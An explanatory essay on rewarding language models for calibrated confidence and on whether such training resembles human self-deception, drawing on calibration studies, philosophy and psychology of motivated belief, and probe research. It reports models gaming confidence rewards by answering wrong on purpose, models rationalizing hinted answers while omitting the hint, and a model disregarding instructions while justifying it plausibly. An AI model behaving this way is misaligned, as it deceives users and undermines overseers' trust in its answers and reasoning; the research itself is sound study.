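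RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Asking the other model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

The separate confidence network, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, did slightly worse than RLCR here. This bears on the objection about brains, because the network should have done better if separating judgement from choice were the key to good calibration. After training on mathematics instead, it separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR on mathematical tests (0.78 compared with 0.67) but not on other subjects. Learning from outcomes seems to matter more than having a separate judge.

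Some overconfidence remains after RLCR training. The error on new questions is still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes gave incompatible answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with RLCR tend to state only a few different confidence values and use the same ones for right and wrong answers.

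*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains a model on the gap between its forecast of its own success and the verifier's result. This gap has the same form as a reward prediction error. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration, including on multi-turn tasks.

### When honesty makes a wrong answer pay

A badly designed reward for honest confidence can teach a model to deliberately give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of zero. This is the safest strategy if good calibration earns enough reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on a similar version of HotpotQA, using different rewards. Under each reward in the table, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence close to zero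 earns about 0.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average for an honest 20% guess | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.20 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 − (1 − *q*)² (RLCR) | −*q*² | +0.04 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² | −2*q*² | −0.12 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 + ln *q* | ln(1 − *q*) | −0.30 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

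If the penalty in RLCR is doubled, the model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately failing whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic reward, the threshold is about 65%. As expected, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

According to Tan and colleagues, a safe reward must meet two conditions. It must be highest on average when the model states its true confidence, and it must give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. RLCR meets the second condition because both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. The doubled penalty fails it because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

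A model does not always exploit an unsafe reward. With the doubled penalty, accuracy barely changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to almost zero on another. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only calibration, not correctness, accuracy was close to zero on every set.

The choice of reward also affects whether a model tends to be overconfident or underconfident. Among the safe rewards, the right-or-wrong reward generally produced the most overconfident models, and rewards that penalise overstating confidence more than understating it produced less confident ones. Developers can use these asymmetric rewards when a confident mistake would be harmful.

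Training can also reward a model for declining to answer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns an amount *c* between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering therefore earns more on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above *c*. Ordinary reinforcement learning often taught models to decline every time. Once a model almost never answers, it has few successes to learn from.

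Arora and colleagues solved this by changing the quantity that training maximises to

(1 − *c*) ln *S* + *c* ln(1 − *E*)

where *S* is the model's rate of success and *E* its rate of error. As *S* approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which keeps up the pressure to solve problems. On AIME problems with *c* = 0.8, wrong answers fell from 79.1% to 8.9% of responses, and right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the original model attempted every problem, it solved 20.9% and the cautious version solved 17.8%, so about two-thirds of the cautious version's attempted answers were right. The method also did better than RLCR with a rule that withheld low-confidence answers.

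### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Unlike confidence rewards, which encourage a model to be sure of itself, some internal signals encourage it to judge itself accurately. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yale and Google Research, used such a signal to make models report their uncertainty more faithfully.

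A model's stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers can estimate that uncertainty by sampling several responses and checking how consistent they are. If a model gives 90% confidence for a claim that only half of its other responses support, that confidence is unfaithful.

During training, the model states its confidence in each sentence it writes. It then predicts what share of those statements are faithful. The accuracy of this prediction is

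*Z* = 1 − (*F*′ − *F*)²

where *F*′ is the predicted share and *F* the measured one. If a response is more faithful than the average for its question, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose three of the four confidence statements in such a response are faithful, so *F* = 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 doubles that part of the advantage, while a prediction of 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75. Less faithful responses get no bonus, so a model cannot gain by correctly predicting that it will do badly.

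The researchers trained models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten question sets, including mathematics. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning for faithfulness, and 0.83 with the added self-assessment. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84 under the same three conditions.

Better faithfulness did not always make confidence more accurate. The study also measured the average squared difference between the models' underlying confidence and whether they were right. For Qwen, this error fell from 0.26 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.19 with self-assessment. For Llama, it rose from 0.20 to 0.26, though it was still below the 0.33 measured before training.

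Liu and colleagues suggest that self-assessment avoids the decline seen with confidence rewards. Their experiments don't establish this, because the full reward also included points for correct answers and for matching confidence to correctness. Faithfulness alone would not prevent overconfidence, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer and reports full confidence in it is perfectly faithful. Such a model can also predict its faithfulness perfectly.

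## Does rewarding one's own thoughts amount to self-deception?

A person can be confidently wrong without deceiving themselves. Under the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), self-deception occurs when a motive or emotion leads a person to acquire or keep a false belief despite evidence against it, and the person may behave as if partly aware of the truth.

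Suppose three shop owners all wrongly believe that their sales will recover. The first has made an error because her accountant gave her the wrong figures. The second has the right figures and is 90% sure of each forecast, but only 60% of his forecasts come true. He is overconfident, perhaps only because he has never checked his record. The third has watched sales fall for months, dreads closing the shop and keeps thinking about the one good week. She is deceiving herself. Van Leeuwen (2013) explains in *Self-Deception* that the term implies that a false belief does not come just from stupidity or a lack of information. All three owners could state the same belief with the same confidence, so measuring calibration would not distinguish them.

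### Three accounts of self-deception

The term "self-deception" suggests lying to oneself. A liar knows the truth and intends to make someone else believe otherwise. If the liar and the victim are the same person, this leads to two paradoxes. That person has to believe both a claim and its opposite, and has to be fooled by their own trick while playing it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson explained self-deception by dividing the mind. Suppose a husband believes, on good evidence, that his wife is unfaithful. This belief is painful, which motivates him to look for reasons to trust her, and he comes to believe that she is faithful. Davidson held that both beliefs remain in his mind, with a boundary between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, the husband believes each of the two contradictory claims but never combines them into a single contradictory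 belief. Davidson denied that the two sides of the boundary are separate agents.

Many philosophers object that the only reason to posit this boundary in the mind is to solve the puzzle. Neuroscience offers some support for a modest division. In *The value of beliefs*, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot describe an experiment in which people's eyes accurately followed small changes in a target's motion, although their verbal reports of the motion were wrong. One brain can evidently hold two conflicting estimates that guide different behaviour. But Davidson's account also requires one estimate to be there to hide the other, which was not the case in this experiment.

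The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that people can deceive themselves without secretly believing the truth. In *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, he says they do so when they acquire a false belief in a suitably biased way. Typically, their evidence favours the opposite conclusion, but a motive distorts how they treat it. For example, a mother who wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties may explain away one bad report after another without ever believing that her daughter is struggling.

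Strong desires often don't bias beliefs, which is a difficulty for Mele. He replies that bias depends on how bad each possible mistake seems. A man who loves a certain chocolate may demand a lot of evidence before he accepts that its maker exploits farmers. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, being wrong could damage his credibility, and he would take the evidence more seriously.

A more serious objection is that self-deceivers often seem to know the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who insists that she is doing well in biology but avoids looking at her test results and feels dread when her teacher emails. Mele answers that she needs only a suspicion that she is failing. Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, argues that this answer works if self-deception is an unwarranted degree of conviction. On this view, self-deception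 is a kind of motivated overconfidence. The student might be 80% sure that she is doing well when her evidence supports only 20%, and her remaining doubt would explain the dread.

In 2011, the biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Someone who believes his own exaggerations shows fewer signs of lying, avoids the mental effort of keeping two stories straight, and may face less retaliation if others find out.

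The evidence for this theory is thin. People are poor at detecting lies, so a liar may gain little by believing the lie. Some data also suggest that people trust strong self-deceivers less. Critics also point out that someone who didn't care about the truth would be equally persuasive and would still have an accurate picture of the world.

### How reward can bias belief in people

Mele's account needs a process by which a motive distorts how a person treats evidence. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that motives influence which memories and rules people bring to mind. A student who wants to believe she will succeed may recall more of her past successes than her failures, then work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. Each step seems reasonable to her, and she does not notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.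 But Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a neutral observer.

Bromberg-Martin and Sharot connect such motives with the brain's reward system. They argue that beliefs can act as internal rewards, and that people value beliefs for being pleasant and for being certain. People seek information more eagerly when they expect good news, and they change their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also become much more confident when someone agrees with them but only slightly less confident when someone disagrees. The reward for rising hope, as in the earlier example of the student whose answer nobody marks, could work the same way.

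A preference for certainty might also help explain why people sometimes form beliefs they hate, as when a jealous husband concludes from little evidence that his wife is having an affair. The belief is painful, but it ends his uncertainty. Mele's explanation is that the husband fears being made a fool of more than he fears accusing her falsely.

Kunda notes that psychologists in the 1970s offered a simpler explanation for many apparent cases of motivated reasoning. They argued that people draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem more plausible given what they already believe. A student who has passed every exam, for example, has good reason to expect to pass the next one.

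Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, designed a game to separate wishes from such expectations. On each trial, 84 people watched televisions and telephones move along a conveyor belt and judged which the factory mostly made. Each person had "invested" in one kind of factory. They received a bonus when they were in that kind and lost points when they were in the other, regardless of their answers. Accurate answers earned extra points, so answering wishfully could only lower their score.

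People nevertheless judged 53.7% of the factories to be the kind they wanted, significantly more than the share of such factories they had visited. They mistook an undesirable factory for a desirable one 31.0% of the time and made the opposite mistake 24.8% of the time. They also stopped watching sooner, and on more mixed evidence, when they concluded that a factory was desirable. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same results.

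Gesiarz and colleagues explained these choices with a model in which a running total of evidence moves between two thresholds, and the person answers when it reaches one of them. The total started at 0.512, on a scale where 0 is the threshold for the undesirable factory, 1 is the threshold for the desirable one, and 0.5 is neutral. Evidence also accumulated faster in desirable factories. The starting point matters less as evidence comes in, but the difference in speed keeps distorting the total, so thinking longer would not necessarily remove the bias.

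The bias was small and depends on circumstances. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* reports that, in a later version of the game, people who felt threatened needed weaker evidence than a control group to reach the unpleasant conclusion. The strength of evidence they needed for the pleasant one did not change.

### When uneven updating is rational

Much of the other evidence for motivated belief comes from experiments in which people estimate their own risk of a misfortune, such as card fraud, then learn the average risk and estimate again. Many studies found that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* argues that this pattern is a statistical artefact. It compared people's changes with those of a rational learner in five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic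 updating.

In an invented example of the problem, two people both think the average risk of card fraud is 30%, and both revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining new evidence with existing beliefs. The first has habits that triple the odds of fraud, and the second has habits that cut them to a third.

| Personal habits | Own risk at first | If the average is really 20% | If the average is really 40% |
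|---|---|---|---|
| Triple the odds | 56.3% | 42.9% (down 13.4 points) | 66.7% (up 10.4 points) |
| Cut the odds to a third | 12.5% | 7.7% (down 4.8 points) | 18.2% (up 5.7 points) |

The first person changes their beliefs more after good news and looks like an optimist, while the second looks like a pessimist, but neither is biased. A fair test therefore has to compare each person's belief changes with those that would be rational for that person.

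*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared how 27 people changed their estimates with how they should have changed them under Bayes' rule. Their estimates changed by 1.08 points more after good news than after bad news, when they should have changed by 0.93 points less. Both changes were too small, by 3.51 points after good news and 5.51 points after bad news. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, also report that the bias persisted in three tests prompted by the criticism.

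If the method produced the bias, the bias should also appear for events that are neither good nor bad. Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that it did, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed replication. A modest bias therefore seems likely, though the dispute has been mostly about method. The factory game avoids much of this difficulty because players did not have to combine an average with private knowledge about themselves.

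### What self-deception would require of a model

The comparison with human self-deception makes sense only if a language model has an internal state that tracks the evidence, its output departs from that state, and reward caused the departure.

Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a model computes while producing its output. Suppose training on self-certainty has led a model to answer 15 with high confidence when the correct answer is 12. A probe could look for signs that the model's internal activity still favours 12.

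If training also erased those signs, the model is simply mistaken, not self-deceived. Some philosophers might hesitate to agree, because a person can deceive himself and then lose track of the truth. In one example, a corrupt official forges his diary, expecting to forget that he did so, and a year later sincerely believes he is innocent. But the official planned the deception while he still knew the truth, and reward training involves no such plan.

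If the signs survive, researchers still need to test whether the reward caused them. They could fit a probe to the original model, keep it fixed, and then train one copy of the model on self-certainty and others on correct answers or random rewards. If every copy switched to 15, the certainty reward would not be the specific cause. If only the copy trained on self-certainty switched, and the probe still indicated 12, Mele's account might fit. Davidson's account would also require evidence that the state favouring 12 helped cause the answer 15.

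Mele's account would still fit imperfectly. A person's motive operates while the person weighs the evidence, but a trained model receives no reward when it answers a user. Training has left it with a habit, and probes can't settle whether a habit counts as a motive. A self-certainty reward also favors no particular conclusion, so it is more like the human preference for certainty than wishful thinking.

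The collapsed model that correctly worked out an amount of sugar but answered 0 comes close to meeting all three conditions. The evidence-tracking state was visible in its chain of thought, and the majority-vote reward had favoured the answer 0. But there is no sign that the model treated 0 as true. If it then used 0 when asked how many bags of sugar to buy, the case for calling the answer a belief would be stronger. Otherwise, the 0 is better described as an output that earns the reward.

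### Right answers inside models that give wrong ones

Models can carry information about the right answer while giving the wrong one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, and because half the conclusions were valid, its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet an internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a discrimination of 0.96, where 0.50 is chance, even on types of argument absent from the probe's training data.

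Most of this knowledge was visible in the raw scores that the model computes for each option before choosing a word. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but its lead tended to be larger for valid conclusions, and the size of the lead alone gave a discrimination of 0.89. If "yes" led by 6 points for valid conclusions and by 4 for invalid ones, for example, requiring a lead of at least 5 would make every answer correct. In the experiment, a single adjustment of this kind raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

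Villuri and colleagues therefore distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might reveal nothing about the truth.

| Condition | Do the output scores separate right from wrong? | Does a probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes |
| Concealed | No | Yes |
| Absent | No | No |

The model that always answered yes was miscalibrated. In another task, models had to check where an ant ended up after a series of moves on a grid. For long paths, discrimination was 0.54 for the output scores and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost no information to detect. For short paths, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that some information did not reach the output.

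It would make sense to check whether the model's score for 12 still rises and falls with the evidence before calling the model self-deceived for being sure of 15. If it does, the only problem may be a badly set threshold. Probes can also mislead. When models wrote free-form answers, Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

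Models do seem to have some knowledge that rarely appears in their answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured knowledge of a fact by how often a scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones. In some cases the internal ranking was perfect, but the model almost never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts. This result satisfies the first two conditions for self-deception but does not address the third, because it does not show that reward caused the gap.

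Two studies of training are relevant to that condition, although both used external rewards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training for human approval. The association between the evidence given to the model and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's underlying beliefs, estimated with multiple-choice questions, changed much less. Training had mostly weakened the model's tendency to report the truth. This fits the alternative that critics raised against von Hippel and Trivers, in which a speaker persuades others by disregarding the truth while keeping an accurate picture of it.

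*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models whose output had collapsed to a single verdict during training with a verifier. A probe fitted beforehand and left unchanged could still read the truth from their internal activity. These models are the nearest parallel to a model that is sure of a wrong answer after training on self-certainty. But a confidence reward pushes next-token probabilities toward certainty throughout a response, so it might damage the internal state more than a verifier's reward does. Testing this would require the experiment described above, which applies a fixed probe to several copies of a model trained with different rewards.

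### Detecting rationalization before it is written

Probes can also reveal whether a model is constructing reasons for an answer it has already chosen. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested this in *Catching rationalization in the act* (March 2026), using multiple-choice questions that each had a plain version and a version with a hint favouring one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a label in the formatting code.

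When a model chose B after a hint for B, Mirtaheri and Belkin classified the response as motivated if the model had chosen A without the hint, and as aligned if it had chosen B without the hint. The two kinds of response can look the same, because a model that switches to B often argues for B without mentioning the hint. For two of the three kinds of hint, the researchers removed responses that mentioned the hint.

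They tested three ordinary released models with 4 to 8 billion weights on four sets of questions about general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Before a model began its chain of thought, a probe could predict whether the response would be motivated, with a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.82. This early probe separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the chain of thought did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for the Llama model.

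In one test of a Qwen model, the researchers also used a probe to identify which of four options the hint had favoured at different points in the chain of thought. The probe was 99% accurate at the start, near the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% accurate by the end. The model may return to the hint as it settles on its answer, even when the text never mentions it.

These results do not establish self-deception. Following an expert's hint can be a rational response to evidence, as can uneven updating. The clearer fault is leaving the hint out of the explanation. The label "motivated" also covers switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so the probe does not show that the model still represents the truth while stating something false. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not vary the models' rewards, nor did they test whether the activity they detected causes the rationalizing or whether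 the probes work outside multiple-choice questions with inserted hints.

External rewards can also produce rationalization. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a Llama model on external scores and then gave it instructions that conflicted with what the scores had rewarded. As training progressed, the model disregarded the instructions more often and wrote more plausible-sounding justifications for doing so. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, because a chain of thought can accurately record a process that is biased toward a conclusion. The pattern appeared in all five tasks, none of which had the model reward itself for being certain, though they used only one model and ran each experiment once.
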